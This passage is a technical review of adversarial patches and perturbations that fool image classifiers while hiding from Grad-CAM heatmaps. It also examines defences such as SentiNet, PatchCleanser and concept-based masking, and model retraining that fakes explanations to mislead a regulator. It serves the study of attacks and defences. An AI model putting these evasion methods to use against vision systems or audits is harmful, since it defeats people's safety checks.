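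The claim about the pixels is true by construction. The classifier always gives the same output for the same pixels, so if it labels the clean photo "French bulldog" and the attacked one "soccer ball", the patch caused the change. Because the attacker picks the target category at random, there is also little reason to expect the heatmap to highlight the dog.

Whether Grad-CAM fails to highlight the patch depends on what counts as highlighting. In their introduction, Subramanya and colleagues expect a correct heatmap to highlight some of the patch's pixels. Grad-CAM may well meet that standard on many photos, since the average hiding patch on VGG19-BN still gets 6.80% of the heat. In their conclusion, they expect a correct heatmap to highlight the patch region. This second standard is closer to what an investigator needs, because a region with less than its share of the heat doesn't stand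 out.

They first write that Grad-CAM is "not necessarily showing the true cause of the prediction", but later make the stronger claim that popular interpretation algorithms don't highlight the true cause. The experiments support the first claim much better.

### Why a patch is a cleaner test than whole-image noise

Earlier attacks on explanations changed every pixel slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for faint noise that would keep a classifier's answer the same but change the map of important pixels. They tested 512 ImageNet photos and three kinds of map, not including Grad-CAM. In one example, the classifier still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps now highlighted a cloud above it. Even with random noise, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed the same on average.

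Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the new maps are wrong. Adding noise produces a different image, and the network may be sensitive to different pixels in it. A gradient map can then be correct for both images, in which case the fragile part is the network.

Subramanya and colleagues raise the related objection that the noise might turn the cloud into strong evidence for "trailer truck", in which case a map that moved to the cloud would be right. They credit this point to Ghorbani and colleagues' discussion section, but that section is about sensitivity to small changes and doesn't mention new evidence.

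A changed map doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, even when the network's output stays fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photos to produce maps they had chosen, while keeping all the class probabilities almost the same. But a network can reach the same probabilities from different evidence, so the new map could still accurately show what the network used in the altered photo.

With a patch, we know where the attacker's changes are. The pixels of the dog and the grass are the same as before, so they can't be why the classifier's answer changed. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that their whole-image attacks don't necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong.

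The patch doesn't completely remove the difficulty, though, because it can create new evidence in cells outside its own area, so a heatmap that highlights those cells is partly right.

### What changed the answer and what the score depends on

"The cause of the wrong answer" can mean what changed the answer from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", or what the "soccer ball" score depends on in the attacked photo. The patch alone caused the change, but the score may also depend on other parts of the photo, because a patch could make the network treat them as evidence.

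Here is a made-up example in which the target's score is $p \times q$, where $p$ comes from the corner and $q$ from the rest of the photo:

| | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Photo with the patch | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch on a blank background | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The patch caused the score's whole rise from 0 to 5. But the score also drops to 0 if we remove the rest of the photo, so it depends on both.

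How to divide the credit depends on what we compare the attacked photo with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, argues that different reference points suit different questions. If the reference is the clean photo, only $p$ has changed, so it gets all 5 points. If the reference is a blank image with $p = q = 0$, both have changed. The Shapley value, which averages each one's contribution over the two orders in which we can add them, then gives each 2.5 points.

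One method that uses a reference image, integrated gradients, could never miss the patch if the reference were the clean photo $x$. It gives pixel $i$ of the attacked photo $\tilde{x}$ the credit

$$\text{IG}_i = (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x_i}\big(x + r(\tilde{x} - x)\big)\,dr$$

where $y^t$ is the target's logit and $r$ moves from the clean photo to the attacked one. Outside the patch, $\tilde{x}_i - x_i$ is zero, so those pixels get no credit. The credit inside the patch adds up to the entire change in the logit. This is little practical help, because an investigator with both photos could find the patch just by comparing them. But it shows that the question about the change has a definite answer, and Grad-CAM, which uses no reference image, doesn't calculate it.

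A heatmap that doesn't highlight the patch may be correct if Grad-CAM only describes what the score depends on now, but people who ask why a model made a mistake usually want to know what changed the answer. If a patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused a car to crash, a heatmap that highlighted the road behind the pedestrian would mislead investigators, even if the network did use the road. Subramanya and colleagues also describe Grad-CAM as highlighting regions that significantly raise the score, which the patch clearly does.

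The defence also fails when the score doesn't depend on the highlighted regions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted parts of an image that could not affect the output, so it can be wrong on the narrower question too.

One simple test would be to paste a finished hiding patch onto a plain grey image. If the classifier still chose the target category, the patch wouldn't need the rest of the photo. Subramanya and colleagues don't report this test. Their universal patches cause the same wrong answer on many photos, which suggests that these patches don't need any particular object in the background, though they could still make use of whatever is there.

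### Covering parts of the image

Subramanya and colleagues also checked their patches with a method called Occluding Patch, which, despite its name, is not an attack. It slides a small black box over the image and records how much the score drops at each position:

$$\text{drop} = y^t(\tilde{x}) - y^t(\tilde{x}\text{ with the box})$$

Positions that cause a larger drop in the score are hotter on the map. This method uses neither gradients nor averaged channel weights. It changes the image and measures how the score changes, so it tests more directly what the score depends on.

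The researchers made the patches to hide from Grad-CAM on GAIN_ext, then measured how much of each kind of map fell on them:

| Method | Ordinary patch | Hiding patch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37.90% | 3.2% | 92% |
| Occluding Patch | 80.44% | 31.59% | 61% |

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers and that the patch is hidden in both maps. The attack clearly transfers to some extent, since the patch's share fell by more than half without the attacker optimising for this method. But 31.59% is still nearly four times the neutral share of 8.2%, and not far below the 37.90% that Grad-CAM gives an ordinary patch on the same network. "Hidden" is therefore too strong for the average Occluding Patch map. Even if we scale the figure down by the constant factor between the earlier energy ratios and the 2019 ones, it is about 24%, or three times the neutral share.

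The same numbers also give some support to Grad-CAM's defenders. About 20% of the Occluding Patch map is outside the patch when the patch is ordinary, compared with about 68% when it is optimised to hide. The target's score therefore seems to depend much more on the rest of the photo with a hiding patch, and Grad-CAM's shift of heat to that area is partly correct. But the shift is too large, because Grad-CAM puts almost 97% of the heat outside the patch.

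The 68% may exaggerate the shift. The rest of the photo covers about 92% of the area, so many small drops there can add up to a large share. Black boxes also produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this may partly explain a drop in the score.

The size of the box matters too. Subramanya and colleagues say the method uses a box of 11×11 pixels, which covers only 3% of a 64×64 patch. The patch might keep working with so little of it missing. A box as large as the patch could cover all the attacker's pixels at once, and the score would then be that of the clean photo with a black corner. At that position, the map would show nearly the full effect of the patch, unless the black corner itself raised the target's score.

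### Attacked photos and ordinary photos

For each photo, the attack searches for a patch that Grad-CAM will miss. Finding one shows that such patches exist, but the attack's success rate doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM misses the cause of an error when nobody is trying to hide it.

VGG19-BN labels about three-quarters of clean ImageNet photos correctly, even though ordinary patches can make it choose the attacker's target almost every time. We therefore can't infer how often it is wrong on clean photos from how often patches fool it. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same comparison when they say that their attacks don't make explanations meaningless.

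Grad-CAM also missed the ordinary "bus" and "potted plant" patches on GAIN_ext, which is some evidence that it can fail without an attack on the heatmap. But those patches are still adversarial, and two categories out of 20 are weak evidence about errors with natural causes.

A better estimate would need known causes that nobody had optimised to be hidden. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers. Researchers add words that give away the label to the training data, check that the trained model relies on them, and see whether an explanation ranks them near the top. Researchers could test Grad-CAM the same way, without an adversary, by adding small symbols to photos.

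### What the sanity checks rule out

Subramanya and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it had done well in a well-known set of tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to find out whether a map depends on what a network has learned:

- **Random weights:** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. A useful map should change as the network loses what it learned.
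- **Random labels:** They shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, a gradient map that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

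Passing both tests shows that the heatmap depends on the network, but not that it highlights the right place. A method that used the weights to pick a random spot in the image and coloured it red would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a reason to reject methods that fail, and Sarpong and Commey describe them as necessary but not sufficient. A hiding patch can reveal a failure that these tests can't, because the researchers know where the attacker's pixels are.

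Grad-CAM's pass on the random-weights test was also not clear-cut. By one measure of image similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did when the ImageNet network's weights were randomised. Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM's result as only partial in their summary of the evidence.

### Is there a general proof?

Sarpong and Commey's survey also includes a general result about gradient-based explanation methods for ReLU networks, and lists Grad-CAM as one of these methods. According to this result, a small change to a typical image can change the explanation by an arbitrarily large amount while leaving the prediction almost the same.

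This result doesn't prove that a patch can be hidden from Grad-CAM, because it covers small changes that preserve the prediction, whereas a patch makes large changes to alter it. Sarpong and Commey also state that they don't provide a self-contained proof, and they refer to attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, neither of which targeted Grad-CAM.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a gradient map can change between two nearby images with the same output, for networks that use softplus in place of ReLU. Such a limit can show that a network is safe from large changes, but not that large changes are possible.

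"Arbitrarily large" is also too strong for a plain gradient map on any particular ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so the map can't change by more than the largest difference between the gradients of any two pieces.

Sarpong and Commey's intuition for the result doesn't fit Grad-CAM well either. They say the prediction is piecewise linear while the explanation is piecewise constant, so the explanation can jump when a small change moves the image from one piece to another. That describes a plain gradient map, but Grad-CAM also includes the activations, which vary continuously with the image. On ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where the channel weights are fixed, the heatmap before normalisation can't jump. The survey's own comparison table lists Grad-CAM as continuous.

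## Can defenders still use Grad-CAM to find a patch?

Grad-CAM can still help defenders find ordinary patches. SentiNet, a detector that Chou and colleagues built around Grad-CAM, caught 98.5% of digital patches and 93.7% of printed ones in their tests. It is much less clear whether SentiNet would catch hiding patches. When Chou and colleagues tried to fool the classifier and Grad-CAM together, they succeeded only about 10% of the time, whereas Subramanya and colleagues succeeded on most photos. Nobody seems to have tested Subramanya and colleagues' patches against SentiNet.

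### How SentiNet works

SentiNet depends on two properties of universal patches. They strongly influence the classifier's output, so Grad-CAM should highlight them, and they still work when pasted into other photos. Ordinary objects usually have only the first property. For example, Grad-CAM may highlight a dog's face when the classifier outputs "boxer", but pasting that face into the corner of a street scene will rarely change the output to "boxer".

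SentiNet checks each photo as follows:

1. It cuts the photo into regions that might contain objects and runs the classifier on each. It notes the two most confident classes other than the answer for the whole photo.
2. It draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the answer and for each of these two rivals. It turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of the map's highest value.
3. It subtracts each rival's mask from the answer's mask. It also keeps the answer's original mask as a candidate.
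4. It pastes the contents of each candidate region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them now get the suspicious answer.
5. It repeats the pasting with random noise in place of the contents, and records how confident the classifier is on average.
6. It compares both numbers with those from clean photos, and flags the photo if they are too unusual.

The subtraction handles heatmaps that cover both the patch and a real object. In a face recognition example, the heatmap for the wrong person covered both the attacker's square and the real face. Subtracting the rival's region removed the face and left the square.

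A large region can change labels just by covering up what is in the clean image, and the noise test helps identify these cases. If noise of the same shape also makes the classifier unsure, the region's size may explain the label changes. A patch typically changes many labels, while noise in its place leaves the classifier's confidence high. SentiNet learns what is normal from clean photos alone, so the defender doesn't need examples of attacks.

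### How many ordinary patches it catches

For the digital test, Chou and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' "toaster" patch against VGG-16. They placed it at random positions on 400 ImageNet photos, covering about 25% of each. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 photos, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those. SentiNet also flagged 4.8% of the clean photos.

At that false alarm rate, if one photo in a thousand contained a patch, about 49 of every 50 alarms would be false. SentiNet would still reduce the number of photos a person has to check, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

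Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed paper patch next to it. The patch fooled the classifier in all 541 frames that contained it, and SentiNet detected it in 93.7% of them. SentiNet also raised false alarms on 9.8% of the 610 frames without the patch. Frames from one video look much alike, so these percentages are weaker evidence about other scenes than results from as many unrelated images would be. But a real system could combine frames, and Chou and colleagues report that a majority vote over every ten frames gave no errors on this video.

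Smaller patches may be harder to catch. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, retested SentiNet on ResNet-50 with universal patches covering 5% to 7% of each ImageNet photo. SentiNet detected 73.04% of the attacks, with false alarms on 7.66% of clean photos. They attribute the missed attacks to the subtraction step, because a rival class's heatmap can also cover the patch, and subtracting it then removes the region that SentiNet is meant to find.

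This explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the published algorithm, which also tests the mask from before the subtraction. The retest may have left that mask out, or it may have failed for another reason. The network and the patch size also changed, so the drop from 98.5% to 73% has several possible causes.

### Attackers who know about SentiNet

A detector's success rate on ordinary patches is weak evidence of how well it will work against an attacker who knows its design. Chou and colleagues therefore attacked their own system. They tried to use noise in one corner of an image to make Grad-CAM highlight the opposite corner, but failed. They also discuss attacks on the step that proposes rival classes, but mostly dismiss these by argument rather than experiment.

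In their main test, they optimised patches jointly for misclassification and hiding, with 40 patches for each weighting of the two goals. Even at the best weighting, only about 10% of the attacked images met both goals. They conclude that hiding a patch directly weakens it, and that attacking Grad-CAM gains an attacker very little.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result with their own defence, Jujutsu, which also finds a suspicious region and moves it to other images. They trained universal patches to fool the classifier while staying out of the region Jujutsu would pick. The patches' average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. This result doesn't directly concern Grad-CAM, because Jujutsu finds the region with SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradient maps over noisy copies of a photo.

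Computing time also limited the search. Even after reducing the number of noisy copies from 50 to 5, Chen and colleagues needed about 18 days to make a patch for one of their datasets. They used 200 training photos, compared with 2,000 for their ordinary patches. A longer search might have found better patches.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares the experiments of Chou and colleagues with those of Subramanya and colleagues, whose findings conflict. The last row gives the share of photos on which both goals succeeded. The ranges for Subramanya and colleagues come from the Markov bound, where a patch counts as hidden if it holds less than half of the heat.

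| | Chou and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues, main test | Subramanya and colleagues, universal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | VGG19-BN | GAIN_ext |
| Each patch must work on | Many photos | One photo | Many photos |
| Patch size | Not stated (about 25% in their detection test) | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Measure of hiding | Overlap with the Grad-CAM region below 0.5 | Energy ratio | Energy ratio |
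| Both goals met | About 10% | 64% to 78% | 92% to 94% |

Whether a patch is universal or made for one photo can't be the whole explanation. A patch made for one photo can exploit whatever that photo contains, but the universal patches on GAIN_ext had to work on unseen photos and still fooled both the classifier and Grad-CAM more than 90% of the time on average.

Universality could still explain part of the difference, because the two studies use "universal" for different tasks. On GAIN_ext, the mask stayed fixed during training, so the patch could rely on the same neighbouring cells every time. Chou and colleagues followed the method of Brown and colleagues, which varies the patch's position, size and rotation. A patch trained that way has to stay hidden wherever it is placed, including on top of the main object. That seems harder, but neither study isolates the effect of this variation.

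The target category may matter too. On GAIN_ext, the universal hiding patch for "cow" failed on most photos, unlike those for the other 19 categories. Chou and colleagues used "toaster" as the target in their examples. If all 40 patches had that target, "toaster" may be another difficult category.

The choice between VGG-16 and VGG19-BN probably explains little. VGG-16 has the same design as VGG19 but with three fewer convolutional layers. Batch normalisation isn't necessary for hiding a patch, because GAIN_ext doesn't have it.

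A less visible difference is the layer that supplies Grad-CAM's feature maps, which Chou and colleagues say is the final pooling layer. If they mean that layer's output, their heatmaps for VGG-16 had 7×7 cells instead of 14×14, so each cell covered more of the image. But the final maps of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are just as coarse, and hiding patches from Grad-CAM worked on both.

The energy ratio measures how well a patch is hidden by adding up the heat on it, while a mask includes every cell above a cut-off, however hot it is. SentiNet's 15% cut-off is low, so its mask can cover all of a fairly cool patch.

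Here are two made-up heatmaps of 14×14 cells, each with a highest value of 1 and a patch under 16 of the cells:

| Heat on the patch | Heat elsewhere | Energy ratio | Share of the patch inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in all 16 cells | 60 cells averaging 0.73 | 6.8% | 100% |
| 1 in four cells, 0 in the other twelve | 6 cells at 0.5 | 57% | 25% |

The first patch's energy ratio equals the average for the hiding patches on VGG19-BN, yet SentiNet would extract the whole patch. The second patch holds most of the heat, but only a quarter of the patch is inside the mask. So a patch can succeed by either measure and fail by the other.

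The example assumes that "overlap" means the share of the patch inside the mask, but Chou and colleagues don't give the formula. If they divided the shared area by the combined area of the patch and the mask, both patches would count as hidden. The measure could explain a large part of the gap or almost none of it, depending on how overlap is defined.

A larger patch could help or hurt the attacker. If the joint test used patches as large as those in the detection test, each one covered about three times the area of a 64×64-pixel patch. The attacker would then have had more pixels to control, but also more of the heatmap to keep low. Heatmap cells over the middle of a large patch respond mostly to the patch itself, and fewer cells are left outside it to carry the evidence. A large patch at a random position is also more likely to cover the main object.

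**Optimisation.** Chou and colleagues tried many weightings of the two goals, so a poor weighting can't be the main problem. But they don't report the number of steps, and they may have penalised the raw heatmap instead of the patch's share of it, which would have made the goals conflict more.

The 10% is also an average over patches, while an attacker would make many and use the best one. The difference may be small, because Chou and colleagues say their patches varied only slightly.

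The successful search shows that a patch can fool both the classifier and Grad-CAM. The failed search is weaker evidence, since a better search might have found such a patch. Grad-CAM may still inevitably highlight patches that have to work at any position.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers who knew about an object detector's defence could often get around it. Defences held up better if they targeted something that patches in general need, such as unusually strong activations. SentiNet similarly relies on the Grad-CAM heatmap to strongly highlight the patch, but the results on VGG19-BN and GAIN_ext suggest that not every patch needs to be highlighted to work.

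### Which experiment would decide

The easiest useful test would be to score the hiding patches on VGG19-BN with SentiNet's 15% mask. The choice of measure could not explain the disagreement if most of the patches overlapped the mask by less than half. If most fell inside it, the two studies might not disagree much.

The next step would be to train universal patches on VGG-16 with the normalised heatmap term. Researchers could change one condition at a time, starting with a small patch in a fixed corner, then moving it to random positions, then enlarging it to 25% of the image. They would need several target categories, including "toaster", with several training runs for each. For every photo, they would record the energy ratio, the overlap with the mask and whether the classifier chose the target. If results dropped sharply when the patch moved to random positions, for example, that would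 suggest position is the main difficulty.

Even that would only show whether patches can keep Grad-CAM from highlighting them. To find out whether they get past SentiNet, researchers would have to run the whole detector, because it might still detect a partly highlighted patch by pasting it onto other images.

A fragment of a patch may be too weak to change how the classifier labels other images. Chen and colleagues found that blanking out a random 75% of the pixels in the suspicious region stopped the targeted misclassification in over 99.9% of cases. But they didn't test connected fragments, which could behave differently from scattered pixels.

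### Patches that work on only one photo

SentiNet may miss a patch made for a single photo even if Grad-CAM highlights it correctly. SentiNet would extract the right region and paste it onto 100 clean images, but the attacker never optimised the patch for those images. If the patch changed few of their labels, SentiNet could mistake it for a harmless image region, such as a dog's face.

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet for universal attacks, and they acknowledge that patches made for specific images may be a challenge and may require rethinking the detection step. The 98.5% figure therefore doesn't apply to either the ordinary or the hiding patches in Subramanya and colleagues' main test. We don't know how well those patches work on other photos, so it's also too early to say that SentiNet would miss them.

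The universal hiding patches change the labels of new photos, so SentiNet's pasting test could expose them, at least if it pasted them in the same corner. But SentiNet has to extract a patch before it can test it, and Grad-CAM places only 0.9% of its heat on these patches on average.

Jujutsu has the same weakness with patches made for a single photo. It flags an image only if the suspicious region produces the same prediction on two other images. Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to universal, targeted attacks, and they had very limited success adapting Jujutsu to untargeted ones.

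Attackers may be able to cause problems for defences of this kind without deliberately hiding the patch from the heatmap. Dutta and Zhang use Grad-CAM to help place their near-invisible patches, but their attack does not penalise heat on the patch. They still report that these patches made several recent defences ineffective.

### Defences that don't need a heatmap

A defender can avoid relying on Grad-CAM by using a method that doesn't need to locate the patch. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Its masks are arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

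PatchCleanser first applies each mask separately. If the classifier gives the same answer every time, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority answer and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. If the minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer.

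PatchCleanser provably gives the right label for any photo that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks before an attacker adds a patch. Once the patch is added, the mask that covers it leaves no attacked pixels, so the answer with that mask is correct and stays correct under any second mask. PatchCleanser rejects a wrong minority answer in the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. It therefore returns the correct label whether that label was in the minority or the majority.

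This argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or which regions Grad-CAM highlights, so a patch that hides from Grad-CAM has no advantage over an ordinary one. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% of photos against any patch covering 2% of the image, even if the attacker knew the defence. Accuracy on clean photos was 83.9%.

The guarantee requires a safe estimate of the patch's size. The hiding patches in the experiments above have four times the area of a 2% patch, so the 62.1% doesn't apply to them. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the real object. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent masking defence, also assumes that the defender knows the patch's size, but makes no assumption about its location or how the attacker made it.

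### Concept-Based Masking

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal et al., 2025) returns to an explanation method, partly to avoid needing to know the patch's size. It uses CRAFT instead of Grad-CAM. CRAFT splits a network's internal activations into recurring patterns called concepts. For the class "church", one concept might respond to spires and another to stone walls.

The defender collects images that the classifier assigns to each class, extracts concepts from them, and ranks the concepts by how much varying each one's strength changes the prediction. For a new photo, the method takes the two top-ranked concepts for the predicted class and maps where they are active. It then blurs the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and runs the classifier again. The reasoning is that a patch has to activate influential concepts, so the blur should land on it. The method doesn't check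 whether the photo contains a patch, so it blurs clean photos as well.

The researchers tested this on ResNet-50 with Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the share of photos for which each defence recovered the right answer. The patch columns include only photos on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier.

| Defence | Clean photos | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
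|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-Based Masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

These results are encouraging, but the comparison isn't quite fair to PatchCleanser. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced its number of masks from 6 to 3, and fewer masks have to be larger to cover every patch position. They also seem to have used the test results to choose their own method's settings, since the figures for those settings are identical in the tuning experiment and the final comparison.

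The results depend heavily on how many pixels are blurred. Blurring the top 2% instead of the top 5% recovered only 52% to 62% of the attacked photos. The method doesn't require the patch's size as an input, but its performance may still depend on it. Two maps at 5% can blur at most 10% of the image, and less if they overlap, so it is unclear how well the same settings would work against a patch that covers 8.2% of the image.

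The biggest gap is that Mehrotra and colleagues tested no attacker who tried to manipulate the concepts, as hiding patches manipulate Grad-CAM. They acknowledge that such an attacker could make a patch that escapes the blur. A higher score than PatchCleanser's against attackers who don't know the defence is not yet evidence of a safer system, because PatchCleanser's guarantee also covers attackers who do.

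They also warn that CRAFT may misrepresent the network's reasoning, and the method could then blur pixels next to the patch instead of the patch itself. A patch might cause this error if it creates its evidence in neighbouring cells, as hiding patches probably do on some networks.

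## What other attacks change both the answer and the explanation?

An attacker can also change both the answer and the explanation by adding faint noise to the whole photo, or by retraining the model to respond to a hidden trigger. Other attacks change the explanation but not the answer. The table compares these attacks with the hiding patch.

| What the attacker alters | Answer | Explanation | Explanation methods attacked |
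|---|---|---|---|
| A small square of the photo (hiding patch) | Changes | Changes | Grad-CAM |
| Every pixel, faintly | Changes | Changes, or stays like the clean photo's | Grad-CAM, class activation mapping, relevance maps and others |
| The model's weights | Mostly stays | Changes | Grad-CAM and others |
| The model's weights, plus a trigger in the photo | Attacker's choice | Attacker's choice | Grad-CAM and others |
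| Some pixels, by faintly blending in another photo | Mostly stays | Changes | Three methods, not including Grad-CAM |

### Faint noise over the whole photo

Subramanya and colleagues adapted their joint objective to noise that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They tested it on about 5,000 ImageNet photos, using 150 steps per photo.

The energy ratio doesn't apply here because there is no patch. Instead, they took the heatmap for the original class and drew a box around the parts above 0.15. The localisation error is the share of photos on which this box doesn't match the object's true box. They also compared each heatmap with the clean photo's heatmap by histogram intersection, which scales both maps to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller value in each cell, so identical maps score 1.

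| Photo | Localisation error | Histogram intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.68% | 1.0 |
| Standard attack | 67.74% | 0.77 |
| Attack with a heatmap term | 76.02% | 0.64 |

Subtracting the intersection from 1 gives the share of the heat that moved. The standard attack, which does not target the heatmap, moved 23% of it, and adding the heatmap term raised this to 36%. The localisation error was already high on clean photos, so its rise of about nine points is harder to interpret.

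Both measures use heatmaps for a class that the network no longer outputs, so they don't show whether Grad-CAM explains the wrong answer correctly. If the noise weakens the evidence for "bulldog" in the dog's part of the image, a correct "bulldog" heatmap should change.

Subramanya and colleagues say they expanded the patch's mask to cover the whole image. With that mask, the printed heatmap term can't influence the noise, because the normalised heatmap always sums to 1 and so the share inside the mask is always 1. They probably used a different term, such as the raw heatmap for the original class.

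An attacker may want the heatmap to look the same as before. *AdvEdge* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues) optimises noise to produce a chosen wrong answer while keeping the explanation close to the clean photo's. Its loss adds the squared difference between the current map and the desired one to the misclassification loss. At each step, it multiplies the change to every pixel by the strength of the edge there, so most of the noise falls on outlines rather than smooth areas and is harder to see.

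The attack and ADV², which it builds on, each produced the wrong answer on all 10,000 test images, on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that their version keeps the maps closer to the originals and needs less noise than ADV².

The networks' average confidence in the wrong answer was 54% to 56% when AdvEdge also had to control class activation mapping, compared with 88% to 94% for plain gradient maps. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM, but both networks average their final feature maps, so Grad-CAM's heatmaps would match those from class activation mapping except for scale and clipping.

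### Retraining the model

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered the network instead of the photos. They imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. A regulator plans to check the model with an explanation method, so the developer retrains it to give innocent-looking explanations and otherwise work as before.

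The loss resembles the hiding patch's joint objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification loss with the correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is lower when the heatmaps are more misleading. The optimiser changes the network's weights $w$, so one training run affects the heatmaps for all photos, including new ones.

The researchers tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}_F$. One moves the highlighted area to the border of the image, another lowers the heatmap's values where they were originally highest, and the third shifts the heatmap's centre of mass. The table shows how often each version worked against Grad-CAM on 10,000 ImageNet photos, and the range of the retrained networks' accuracy.

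| Network | Heat moved to frame | Hottest places cooled | Centre moved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 70.6–72.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% | 74.2–74.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 98.3% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 72.4–73.7% |

Heo and colleagues set a separate success cut-off for each column, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points.

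Swapping two explanations was harder. In pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the goal was to make the "elephant" heatmap highlight the fire engine and vice versa. This worked on 76.0% and 87.5% of the pictures with ResNet-50, but on only 4.0% and 0% with DenseNet-121.

Retraining might have changed which parts of a photo the network relies on, in which case the new heatmaps would be right. To check, the researchers disturbed parts of photos in the order given by a heatmap and measured how quickly the network's score fell. The scores of the original and retrained DenseNet-121 fell almost equally fast when the order came from the original heatmap, but more slowly than with a random order when it came from the misleading one.

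The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same regions, but its new heatmap highlighted different ones. This is strong evidence that Grad-CAM can be wrong, although the check covers only one network and one version of the attack.

### Heatmaps of score differences

Retraining can exploit the weakness that Kim and colleagues pointed out, because adding the same amount to every category's map changes the heatmap but not the answer. In this made-up example, retraining adds 20 to every category at the edge of the photo:

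| Category | Edge before | Object before | Edge after | Object after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Each logit is the sum of its two cells. All three logits rise by 20, so the probabilities stay the same, but the edge's share of the "dog" heatmap rises from 0% to 77%.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, proposed subtracting the rival categories first. In the version they recommend as the default, they replace the logit $y^c$ with its lead over the average rival:

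$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y^j$$

where $C$ is the number of categories. The rest works like Grad-CAM.

In the example, the edge's value for "dog" becomes 20 − 20 = 0 and the object's becomes 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so all the heat returns to the object. Another version subtracts only the highest rival logit, and a third uses a smooth average that gives more weight to higher rival logits.

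Raising a single logit changes its gap to every other logit, since the subtraction cancels only what all the logits share. Piland and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that the method is robust because raising one logit leaves the gaps unchanged.

To test the method, they retrained four networks for one epoch to produce heatmaps that matched a false target, called a SHAM (salience-hoax activation map), which highlights a frame around the image. On DenseNet's 7×7 grid, the frame covers 28 of the 49 cells. They chose this size to make the false maps about as spread out as the heatmaps of some networks trained with human guidance.

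The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's heatmaps before and after retraining, on 5,000 ImageNet photos. Lower values mean the heatmaps changed less.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| DiffGradCAM, average rival | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
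| DiffGradCAM, highest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

The average-rival version changed much less than Grad-CAM on the three older networks, but slightly more on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++, an older variant that doesn't subtract rivals, changed even less on DenseNet (0.030) and Inception (0.035). These scores measure stability, not correctness. A method that drew the same map for every photo and network would score zero, the best possible result.

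On untampered networks, the average-rival version gave almost the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. This is probably because ordinary training changes how categories score relative to each other but has little effect on their average, so subtracting the average rival removes almost nothing.

### Models with a hidden trigger

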